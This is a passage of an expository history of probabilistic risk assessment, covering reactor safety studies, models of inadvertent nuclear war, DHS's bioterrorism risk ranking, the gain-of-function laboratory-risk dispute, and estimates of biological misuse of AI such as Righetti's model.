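Some omissions consistently make a plant look safer than it is. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objects that reactor risk assessments assume plants always comply with safety requirements, although plants report more than a thousand violations a year. At Three Mile Island, workers had broken the rules by leaving two valves closed on the backup water supply. The Union also disputes the assumption that a reactor's pressure vessel cannot fail. Rasmussen's team had considered such a failure and found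 it too unlikely to affect the total, but the owners of the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts later shut it because its vessel had become brittle.

### NUREG-1150 and the accident record

The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, appeared in final form in 1990 and covered five plants, including the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed. Its main advance was its treatment of uncertainty. Where data were lacking, for example on how much pressure a containment could survive, panels of specialists supplied probability distributions. The analysts ran these through a form of Monte Carlo simulation to show how much each uncertain input contributed to the range of results.

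For accidents that begin inside the Surry plant in Virginia, the average estimate of the chance of core damage was about 1 in 25,000 per year, with a 90% range from about 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 8,000. This range is nearly as wide as Rasmussen's factor of five either way. For earthquakes, the average was about 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 40,000, depending on which of two expert groups' earthquake estimates the analysts used. The analysts published both figures. Averaging them would have hidden a fivefold difference that came from disagreement between seismologists.

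Only the first line of Rasmussen's results can be checked against the accident record. American plants have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. At the predicted rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of melts is 0.25 and the chance of at least one is 22%, so the prediction is compatible with the record. But even after fifty years of operation, there have been too few accidents to settle the rate, because one in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any true rate from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900.

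The world record is less favourable. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years since 1975, commercial power plants have had three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The rate in WASH-1400 implies one, and about an 8% chance of three or more. The comparison is rough because Rasmussen's figures applied to American plants of the 1970s and Chernobyl had a very different design, though Fukushima's reactors were similar to one of the two he had studied. Counting the three reactors that melted at Fukushima separately brings the total to five and lowers the chance of at least that many to 0.4%. But they did not fail independently, since one tsunami flooded the equipment of all three. A model that treats neighbouring reactors as independent will therefore misestimate both the number of accidents and the size of the worst one.

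The NRC now combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement when it regulates plants. This use is more modest than what some AEC officials had in mind in 1972, and better supported, because an engineer can use an accident tree to find the weakest valve without trusting the overall accident probability calculated from it.

### From false alarm to nuclear launch

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses fault trees to model an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, in which one country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The model follows American warning procedures and assumes that Russian ones work in much the same way.

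| Step | Evidence in the model |
|---|---|
| A sensor gives a first sign of attack, and operators investigate | 43 to 255 such alarms a year in the US, 1977–1983 |
| A second type of sensor seems to confirm it | None in four of those seven years, two a year in the other three |
| Officers have high confidence in the warning and brief the president | Estimated from an absence of past cases |
| The president orders a launch before the missiles would land | Estimated from an absence of past cases |

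In the model, a first alarm during a crisis can go straight to the president without confirmation from a second sensor if operators cannot explain it in time. The chance that an alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available for a decision and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. If alarms take 2 minutes to resolve on average, 0.7% remain unexplained when leaders have 10 minutes to decide, and 8% when they have 5. The time available depends on where a missile is launched. One from a submarine close to the coast could leave leaders with almost no time, while one from the other side's homeland might leave up to half an hour.

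Barrett and colleagues put the most likely number of crises at one in 50 years, based on the Cuban missile crisis, with an upper limit of three. Each crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days. Crises take up only about 14 hours per year on average but account for roughly half of the modelled risk. Even at the peacetime rate, each country would have about eight first-stage alarms during an average crisis.

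The last two steps have no failures to count. For these, the model starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the number of occasions, n, when the step could have happened but didn't. The average of the updated distribution is 1/(n + 2). After 10 alarms without a launch, for example, the estimated probability that the next alarm leads to one is 1 in 12. This is a standard way to handle an absence of data, but the starting assumption strongly affects the result.

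It also makes the model treat each alarm as more dangerous when there have been fewer in the past, because there is then less evidence that officers dismiss them. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this is odd. At the second-stage average of 0.86 alarms a year over 37 years, about 0.025 a year would reach the president. Halving the number of alarms cuts this only to 0.024. In reality, halving false alarms would presumably help much more than that.

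The preprint gives results for two cases. A false alarm can lead to a launch at any time in the base case, but only during a crisis in the alternative.

| Annual chance of inadvertent war | Median | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch possible at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Launch possible only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The high end of the base-case range is 350 times the low end. If each rate stayed constant for 50 years, the chance of war would be about 1% at the low end and 97% at the high end. A minority of high results pulls the mean up to more than twice the median, so the choice of average affects how alarming the study looks. The absence of a war doesn't narrow the range much. Forty years without war would have only a 5% chance at an annual rate of 7%, which is evidence against that rate, but a 45% chance at 2%.

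The comparisons between policies are more useful. If both countries moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other had done so, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% in the base case and from 0.3% to 0.03% in the alternative. The move lowers the risk under either set of assumptions, though the size of the benefit varies. In both cases, ordinary false alarms produce a far larger number of serious warnings than nuclear terrorism does, even though the figures for terrorism are very uncertain.

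A second policy, keeping each country's forces at lower alert half the time, cuts the median to 0.5%. This result follows almost directly from the model's assumption that a country at lower alert never launches on a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues caution that analysts would have to study either policy's effect on other risks, including deliberate war, before recommending it. For example, lower alert might tempt an enemy to attack, a possibility the model does not include.

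### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a wider review requested by Congress, lists seven classes of scenario that could lead to nuclear war: preventive, pre-emptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. A catalytic war is one that a third party sets off between two others. False alarms belong to the misinformed class, so even a perfect version of the 2013 model would cover only part of the risk.

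The committee warned that the seven classes overlap and that analysts must account for the dependencies between them. For instance, a conventional war could escalate and also make leaders more likely to believe a false alarm. In an invented example, there is a 2% annual chance of a crisis, a 10% chance of a serious false alarm during it and a 5% chance that leaders respond by launching. The chance of a launch through this chain is then 1 in 10,000 per year. If the crisis raises the chance of an alarm to 30% and of a launch to 20%, the result is 12 times higher. The 2013 model allows for more dangerous alarms during a crisis, but it takes the chance of a crisis from outside the model, so American and Russian decisions in the model cannot change it.

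Earthquake modellers also face large uncertainties, but building codes don't change how likely an earthquake is. The National Academies point out that decisions and perceptions do change the risk of nuclear war, and that experts disagree on whether buying more weapons or building missile defences raises or lowers it. If an analyst doesn't know whether a policy raises or lowers the risk, using a wider range for the size of its effect doesn't solve the problem.

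The committee therefore concluded that a figure for the overall risk of nuclear war "may have little or no policy relevance". It was more positive about narrower questions, such as how likely a border detector is to pick up a given level of radiation, or how often to inspect particular nuclear facilities. The National Academies also found that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones, which fits the submarine result. Errors that affect both sides of a comparison equally can cancel out, although this fails if a policy affects something the model leaves out.

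The second report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), examined the US government's own risk analyses. The committee found many analyses of specific questions but few of the overall risk. One exception was a tool at US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, for judging whether deterrence might fail. Analysts there update their assessments daily, and officials briefed the president on them at least twice early in the war in Ukraine. But the tool is qualitative, and its official scope excludes accidental and inadvertent launches, which the 2013 model was built to estimate.

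The government's models of the effects of nuclear weapons also have gaps. The National Academies found that the Defense Department's models concentrate on immediate military effects and leave out political, economic and social ones, partly because nobody has required that they be included. Cold War planners ignored injuries from broken glass because they didn't consider them militarily important, although at Hiroshima and Nagasaki windows broke over an area nearly 16 times larger than the area of serious structural damage. A model's estimate of harm may therefore be low because its sponsor didn't ask for some kinds of harm to be included.

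### Pumps and presidents

Modellers of AI-enabled cyberattacks now cite WASH-1400 as a precedent, but its strength came from records of component failures. If a type of pump fails 20 times in 1,000 tests, its failure rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%, and engineers can run more tests if they need a narrower range. If leaders had faced five apparently genuine warnings of attack and never launched, the method in the 2013 model would put the chance of a launch at the next warning at 14% on average, with a 95% range from 0.4% to 46%. Nobody can run more trials to narrow that range, and the next president may not behave like the last one.

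The record of false alarms doesn't remove this difficulty. Analysts can learn a good deal about sensors from hundreds of first-stage alarms a year, but very little about what a leader would do with ten minutes to decide. If a model multiplies the well-measured alarm rate by a guess about the leader's decision, the result is still about as uncertain as the guess.

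## Counting bioterrorism and laboratory risks, 2006 to 2016

Like a nuclear launch, a biological attack begins with a person's decision, and there have been too few attacks to estimate how often people decide to carry one out. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) nevertheless used the reactor engineers' method for its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006. A 2004 presidential directive had required the department to assess biological threats every two years so that the government could decide which defences to fund.

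A few years later, scientists multiplied a similar chain of probabilities to argue about accidents in virus laboratories. Their chain did not include an attacker, but their results still differed by a factor of millions.

### From an attacker's choices to a ranking

The Department of Homeland Security's assessment of biological threats covered 28 agents. It used an event tree with 17 stages, according to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, part of a review published in 2008. The tree began with how often a group would attempt an attack, then branched on the type of target, the agent and the means of spreading it. Later stages covered obtaining, producing and transporting the agent, the attack itself and the response. The authorities had a chance to intercept or detect the attack at five of the stages.

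Specialists supplied a probability for every branch. A typical path had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and might cause tens of thousands of deaths. A path with that probability and 20,000 deaths adds only 0.000002 to the expected deaths, so the result depended on adding up many paths. A tree with every branch followed to the end would have had about a billion paths, but many branches stopped early, for example because the attackers failed to make the agent. The tree for one agent had only 1,184 paths, and the largest tree had 192,928.

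A separate model estimated the deaths on each path, based on how much of the agent the attackers released, how efficiently it spread and how much treatment would help. DHS ran each agent's tree 500 times in a Monte Carlo simulation. It then weighted the results by the chance that attackers would choose that agent, and ranked the 28 agents by expected deaths.

The chance of selection mattered a great deal because the experts' estimates gave three of the 28 agents a combined share of about 80%. Washburn (2008), in *Review of BTRA Modeling*, examined how DHS had obtained these numbers. The tree needed 896 of them, one for each agent at each of 32 combinations of attack frequency and target. DHS asked each expert for only one input per agent, about the "known preferences of terrorists", and filled in the rest by proportion. It then adjusted the inputs with formulas that included each agent's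 lethality, so lethality would have been counted twice if an expert had already considered it.

Ranking by agent also made some good defences easy to miss. Most contagious diseases ranked low individually, as Washburn noted, but a single measure might work against all of them. A reader working down the list from the top would have reached that measure late or not at all.

### Risk without a unit

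DHS divided every agent's risk by the total, so that the 28 averages added up to 1. The National Research Council pointed out that if the country installed cheap detectors, trained people to take shelter and cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the numbers in the ranking would change. Decision makers could see that one agent carried twice the risk of another, but not whether the risk was 2 expected deaths a year or 20,000.

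In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that White House officials had asked for relative risk and found it useful, and that the division could be removed at the push of a button. Relative risk is enough to decide which agent to study first, but not whether a billion-dollar vaccine programme is worth buying, which was closer to the directive's purpose.

The division also hid a mistake. DHS allowed for groups that would keep attacking until stopped. If each further attack has a 90% chance of success, a group that succeeds once will average 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, successful attacks in total. The formula in the DHS report gave 1.25. DHS accepted that the formula was wrong, but replied that the number multiplied every agent's risk equally and so cancelled out. This is a fair defence of the ranking, but the ranking would also have been the same if DHS had underestimated the danger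 by a factor of eight. DHS estimated that the error actually changed absolute risk by a factor of about two.

The two sides also disagreed about the 500 runs. The review showed that they made no difference to the overall distribution of deaths, because each uncertain probability enters a path only once, so using its average gives the same result. DHS answered that without the ranges, leaders would have treated the ranking from 1 to 28 as settled. Both points are right, and DHS's is a good reason to keep the ranges, since agents whose ranges overlap heavily can't be ranked reliably.

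### An attacker who can see the defences

The review's main objection, which would have applied even if all the mathematics had been correct, was that the 2006 tree treated a terrorist's choice of agent as a random event with a probability fixed in advance. A terrorist who sees that the government has stockpiled a vaccine against one agent may switch to another, whereas strengthening one valve in a reactor doesn't make a different valve more likely to break. If scientists had discovered that an agent was far deadlier than anyone thought, the tree's estimated deaths would have risen, but its probability that terrorists would choose that agent would have stayed the same.

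The National Research Council argued that the probability of each choice by an adversary should be an output of the analysis rather than an input. It wanted models of an intelligent adversary, who observes defences and chooses actions accordingly.

An invented example with two possible attacks, X and Y, shows the difference. Without defences, X would kill 10,000 people and Y would kill 6,000. Experts estimate that an attack, if one takes place, has a 70% chance of being X and a 30% chance of being Y. The government can spend its whole budget defending against one of them or split it between the two.

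| Defence | Deaths if X | Deaths if Y | Expected deaths, fixed 70/30 | Deaths if the attacker picks the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 6,000 | 8,800 | 10,000 |
| All against X | 1,000 | 6,000 | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| All against Y | 10,000 | 600 | 7,180 | 10,000 |
| Split | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

With fixed probabilities, X has by far the higher risk, and the best policy is to spend the whole budget against it. But an attacker who sees this will use Y, which raises the expected toll from 2,500 to 6,000. Splitting the budget is best against such an attacker, although it ranks second with fixed probabilities.

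Both columns could be wrong. If the government defends only against X, and the attacker then chooses Y with probability q, the expected toll is 1,000 + 5,000q. This is lower than the 4,000 from splitting the budget as long as q is below 60%. q is 30% under the experts' fixed probabilities and 100% if the attacker is perfectly informed. To choose between the two defences, an analyst could ask the experts whether attackers would choose Y more or less than 60% of the time if the government defended only against X.

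The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposed three ways to build the attacker's choice into a model. The simplest kept much of the event tree but let the attacker choose the most damaging branch at each of their decisions, while interceptions and accidents stayed random. In another, the government chooses its defences, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. The third used game theory.

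All three are cautious by design. The National Research Council noted that if the attacker has a goal other than killing as many people as possible, the defender can only do better than the model predicts. In the example, once the government has split its budget, no attacker can push the toll above 4,000, but the government gives up the chance of a toll of 1,000 if the attacker chooses X anyway.

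### The department's reply

DHS denied that it had ignored the attackers' intelligence. Its experts came from the intelligence community and, before giving their probabilities, had discussed what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions. According to the department, a member of the review panel had defended this at a 2007 meeting as a possible reading of the numbers. DHS also reported that a simpler decision analysis, run alongside the tree, agreed with 75% to 80% of the tree's prioritisation.

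The stronger part of the reply addressed the panel's alternative, a model in which the attacker always finds the most damaging option. Such an attacker would have to know which early choices lead to the most deaths many steps later, and the US government couldn't always predict this after a decade of work on consequence models. Terrorists would act on what they believed an attack would do, and DHS had no data on those beliefs. A model that assumes perfect knowledge might lead the government to spend heavily on defending against attacks that no real group would think of or manage to carry out.

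But the reply doesn't answer the objection about fixed numbers. An expert who says 70% for X has presumably considered the defences that exist today. If the government then builds a new defence against X, the 70% is out of date. DHS could have met much of the objection, without assuming an all-knowing attacker, by asking the experts again for each possible set of defences. The experts would then have had to estimate several times as many selection probabilities as the 896 the tree already needed.

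Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, later defended the department's general approach. They were not neutral, since Steven Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS, and Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt had supplied the survey of experts that DHS attached to its reply. They calculated expected losses by multiplying the chance of an attack by its chance of success and by its consequences, and called the result a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether they concern a terrorist, a storm or a machine.

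A defender who doesn't know what an attacker will do can still reasonably assign probabilities to it, but using those probabilities to choose a defence causes problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, gave the example of an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five attacks. He avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they are unlikely to work, so he picks the third. Any ranking the experts produce will then be wrong, because the attacker changes his choice in response to it.

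Keeping the ranking secret doesn't remove the problem. In a second example by Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or from both to 200,000 each. Protecting against B alone is better if the attacker knows only these odds, because he would choose B. Protecting against both is better if he can find out beforehand whether B would work. He then uses B in the 60% of cases where it would, and turns to A in the other 40%, where it succeeds 30% of the time. Protecting against both saves 576,000 lives on average in this case, while protecting only against B saves 540,000.

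The result depends on how much the attacker can learn. If his research could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, he would choose B whatever he found, and the first policy would again be the right one. A modeller therefore has to ask what an attacker could discover before acting, a question that no stage of the 2006 tree covered.

One popular argument against the assessment is weaker than these. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and colleagues, all members of the review panel, imagined applying the method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In their example, experts would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to aircraft as the weapon, and multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. But an event tree adds up the risks of all its paths,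 so splitting one threat into a thousand unlikely versions doesn't lower the total if the probabilities are sound. A small figure for that particular attack would have misled only a reader who mistook it for the risk of terrorism as a whole.

The National Research Council recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. DHS found this hard to reconcile with the panel's interim report, which had called the method adequate but incomplete. It also said that the panel had criticised an epidemic model planned for 2008 instead of the one used in 2006, and that the 2006 assessment had applied that type of model to only six contagious agents. According to DHS, some of this criticism came from an email by Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had seen about an hour of one presentation. He had warned that using a complex model without adequate data was likely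 to make the conclusions worse.

DHS was probably right that the verdict was too sweeping, since an analyst could still use the tree to find which stages mattered most. But the panel's warning was sound when it came to using the tree to choose between defences, which was the tree's main purpose.

### Bird flu in ferrets

Lipsitch soon became a central figure in another dispute about biological risk. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people.

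The researchers wanted to learn which changes in wild viruses might warn of a pandemic, but critics feared that an accident with an altered virus would cause one. In October 2014, after several safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments, usually called gain-of-function research, that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible.

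Both sides reasoned along the same chain. A worker becomes infected in the laboratory, carries the virus out and passes it on, and the outbreak grows beyond control. The basic calculation is:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of an infection × chance that it starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

A laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year.

### Three published answers

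In *The Unacceptable Risks of a Man-Made Pandemic*, Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester (2012) calculated only the early part of the chain, the chance that a pathogen escapes from a laboratory into the community. They put the chance of an escape from one laboratory at 0.3% a year and counted 42 laboratories that worked with live viruses such as SARS. At that rate, there is an 80% chance of at least one escape in about 13 years, though most escapes might go no further.

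In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who had helped to design Dark Winter, estimated how many deaths laboratory infections could be expected to cause. American records showed four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at the second-highest level of containment, or about 0.2% a year. Simulations of flu outbreaks suggested that between 5% and 60% of such infections would spread widely. From these figures, they calculated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic and an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

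Most years would have no deaths. Dividing the expected toll by the chance of a pandemic gives 20 million to 1.4 billion deaths per pandemic. This is roughly the number who would die if a third of the world's 7 billion people caught the virus and it killed between 1% and 60% of them.

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He objected that an average over many laboratories was a poor guide to the risk at his own, and lowered the estimate to account for its protections, including extra containment, vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and plans to isolate anyone exposed. He concluded that an infection that spread to others would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

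| Estimate | What it measures | Published result | Chance per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz and Sylvester | An escape from any of 42 laboratories | 80% in about 13 years | 0.3% (escape) |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Expected deaths from one typical high-containment laboratory | 2,000 to 1.4 million a year | 0.01% to 0.1% (pandemic) |
| Fouchier | Onward spread from his own laboratory | Less than once in 33 billion years | Less than 0.000000003% (onward spread) |

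The headline figures are a probability over 13 years, a number of deaths and a waiting time, so they can't be compared directly. The last column puts them on roughly the same scale, although the three rows still refer to different stages in the chain of events. Lipsitch and Inglesby's chance of a pandemic is between 3 million and 30 million times Fouchier's chance of onward spread, even though a pandemic is rarer than onward spread.

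### Where the gap comes from

Part of the dispute concerned the first number in the chain, the rate of laboratory infections. The infections in the American records came from bacteria and a fungus, not viruses, so Fouchier could argue that the rate for a flu laboratory was lower. But the absence of viral infections doesn't show that it was much lower. Zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any true rate up to about 0.15% a year, which is close to the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Many of those laboratories didn't work with viruses, so the upper limit for those that did is higher. The four recorded infections are also compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.5% a year.

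Nearly all of the gap comes from the reductions that followed. Fouchier's estimate is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest by a factor of more than 3 million, equivalent to between six and seven safeguards that each stop nine accidents out of ten. But these safeguards can fail from a common cause, as the cooling systems at Browns Ferry did. For example, a worker who doesn't know that an accident has happened won't take antiviral drugs or go into isolation.

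In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a sample of a fairly mild bird flu with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. The recipients didn't know the sample contained H5N1, so they had no reason to take precautions against it. Nobody became infected, but a risk calculation based on the safeguards for H5N1 would have missed the danger.

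A small doubt is enough to overturn an estimate as low as Fouchier's. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his laboratory has some hidden weakness that raises its risk to Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate for a typical laboratory, that possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million a year. This is more than 3,000 times his published limit of once in 33 billion years. To defend the limit, he would have to be almost certain that no such weakness exists, and no laboratory has a long enough record to justify that certainty.

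Fouchier had a better case on the later steps. A virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people, and none of the ferrets that caught his altered virus through the air died of it. Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure combines easy spread among humans with the 60% death rate recorded for natural H5N1, which may be too high because doctors tend to miss mild cases. The top of their range is about 700 times the bottom. The death toll accounts for a factor of about 70, and the chance of wide spread accounts for most of the remaining factor of 10. Nobody can ethically test either number for an altered virus.

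Past accidents suggest that onward spread is possible but far from certain. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. The Singapore and Taipei infections went no further, but the Beijing outbreak reached several people outside the laboratory and killed one before health workers stopped it. Flu would be harder to stop because people can pass it on before they feel ill. Many scientists think the 1977 H1N1 flu pandemic came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because the virus was almost identical to strains from the 1950s. This is weak evidence about a modern laboratory in Rotterdam, but it makes it hard to believe that research accidents of this kind are practically impossible.

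### Gryphon's comparison

The pause in funding left US officials with estimates that supported opposite policies. The National Institutes of Health commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to study the research's risks and benefits for the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government. Gryphon published a draft of its *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* in December 2015 and the final version in 2016.

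Gryphon mainly compared altered viruses with the natural viruses that laboratories were already studying, because much of the uncertainty would affect both in the same way. It didn't try to settle whether a pandemic would come once in a thousand years or once in a billion, since there was too little data on how often people in these laboratories make mistakes or become infected.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an infection with a natural strain has a 10% chance of starting an epidemic that kills 1 million people, and that an infection with an altered strain has a 20% chance of starting one that kills 3 million. The altered strain would be six times as dangerous, whatever the chance of a laboratory infection.

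| Chance of a laboratory infection per year (invented) | Expected deaths, natural strain | Expected deaths, altered strain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 200 | 1,200 | 6 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |

An official can use this ratio to identify the experiments that add the most risk without first deciding whether Lipsitch or Fouchier is right about accidents. The ratio would be wrong if the alteration made workers more likely to catch the virus, or if laboratories handled altered strains more carefully, because the infection rates would no longer cancel.

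The ratio also can't show whether an experiment is worth doing. A sixfold increase from 200 expected deaths to 1,200 would be very hard to justify, while one from 0.1 to 0.6 might be acceptable for a useful vaccine. The National Research Council had found the same weakness in the DHS ranking. Gryphon had a better reason for accepting it than DHS, which had calculated absolute figures and then removed them. Gryphon doubted that anyone could calculate them reliably.

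Gryphon assessed the benefits mostly qualitatively. It asked what each kind of experiment could contribute to vaccines, drugs and the surveillance of wild viruses, how soon, and whether a safer method could do the same. For example, altering vaccine strains to grow faster has a direct use in production. Knowing which mutations help bird flu spread is useful for surveillance only if health agencies collect enough samples and can act on a warning.

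The risks and benefits therefore never appeared on a common scale. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is right, one laboratory has to save an average of 2,000 lives a year to offset its risk, whereas even one life saved in a decade would be enough if Fouchier is right. Any judgment about whether the benefits outweighed the risks still depended on the absolute risk, which Gryphon had declined to estimate.

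Drawing on the assessment, the advisory board concluded in May 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function experiments was risky enough to need extra oversight. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of individual proposals. Reviewers had to judge whether the potential benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work equally well. The rules set no upper limit on the probability of a pandemic or the expected number of deaths, so the decision rested on the reviewers' judgement.

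After the COVID-19 pandemic and the argument over its origin, US policy became stricter. A 2024 policy required review of a wider range of research. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the White House had replaced the 2024 policy. The order gave officials 120 days to replace it, but they missed the September deadline.

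## Estimating biological misuse of AI, 2019 to 2026

The scientists who argued about altered flu viruses published estimates of how many people might die. But when AI developers began to worry about misuse of their systems in 2019, they tested what each system could do and decided whether to release it without estimating the harm that would follow. Detailed estimates of this harm for biological weapons came in 2025.

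### From staged release to thresholds

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. The company feared that people would use it for fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest version at first. It released larger versions over the next nine months and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. This approach, which developers call a staged release, suits harms like spam that show up early and in small amounts, but biological misuse might go unnoticed until it had caused an epidemic.

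In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted written capability thresholds. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required stronger safeguards once a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook. The wording was about risk, but the developers planned to judge that risk mainly by testing what their models could do.

In an OpenAI study from January 2024, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat, some with the internet alone and others with GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this a mild uplift at most and acknowledged that it was hard to turn such results into a threshold for risk. The same gain in accuracy could correspond to very different increases in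 the frequency of epidemics.

Thresholds still have practical advantages. A developer can test a model fairly quickly, repeat the test on the next one and let outsiders check the score. It also doesn't have to estimate explicitly how many people want to start an epidemic, which is probably the hardest number in the calculation to estimate. But whoever sets the threshold makes that estimate implicitly. A developer that adds safeguards when a system helps 10% more novices, but not when it helps 5% more, has assumed something about what those novices would do.

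In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues called for analysing the whole chain of steps leading to an attack, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, rather than testing only a model's biological knowledge. They also concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. That conclusion applied to the models of 2024, but the case for studying the whole chain doesn't depend on it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) does part of this analysis by matching the abilities of ESM3, a family of AI models for protein research, to particular steps in the chain. This can identify where a system might help an attacker, but not how much more likely an attack becomes.

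### Righetti's model

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to calculate that. Luca Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, and his model covers a single pathway. One person, or a group of up to five, makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The attackers take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. He left out governments, larger groups and agents that don't spread between people, such as anthrax, so the total risk from biological misuse would be higher. The formula is:

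expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment. L is the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles such as detection. R is the share of these capable people who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

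Righetti calculated the first four separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else. There are more than 100 times as many science graduates as biology PhDs, but he thought a biology PhD was 20 times as likely as a science graduate to succeed in the laboratory.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
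|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: practical success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The arrows show what changes in his main AI scenario. For all three groups, E is 20% and D is 2.5 million, with or without AI.

The 1% estimate for science graduates depends heavily on how long they persist. Righetti estimated that of the would-be attackers who put in one month of work, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. He also used *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median respondent put a graduate's chance of success at 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Of every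 100 graduates who put in a month, 16 stop between three and six months, 8 stop between six months and a year, and 8 continue for a year or more. The combined rate is 0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7%, or about 1%, and the last 8 people account for more than half of it. An AI system would have to help people in their first few months to change the total much, because most give up after that.

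Righetti estimated E by multiplying three probabilities. He put the chance that at least one known virus design could cause an epidemic at about 40%, the chance that the attacker would pick a suitable one at 50%, and the chance that it would then start an epidemic at 80%. The product is 16%, which he rounded to 20%. The first probability concerns a fact that is the same for all attackers. If no known design works, every attacker who relies on one will fail, every year, but if some do, the annual risk is 2.5 times the model's average. The survey respondents split into two camps on this question, so few of them held a view close to the average.

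### What AI changes

The main AI scenario assumes two test results. In a trial that randomly assigns access to the AI system, access raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. Security specialists give AI-assisted attack plans an average score of 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for teams using only the internet in an earlier study.

The first result raises L for graduates from 1% to 11%. Righetti assumed that a system this good would also double the PhDs' success rate and raise everyone else's tenfold. He also doubled R for the two less expert groups, because more people might try if the task became easier.

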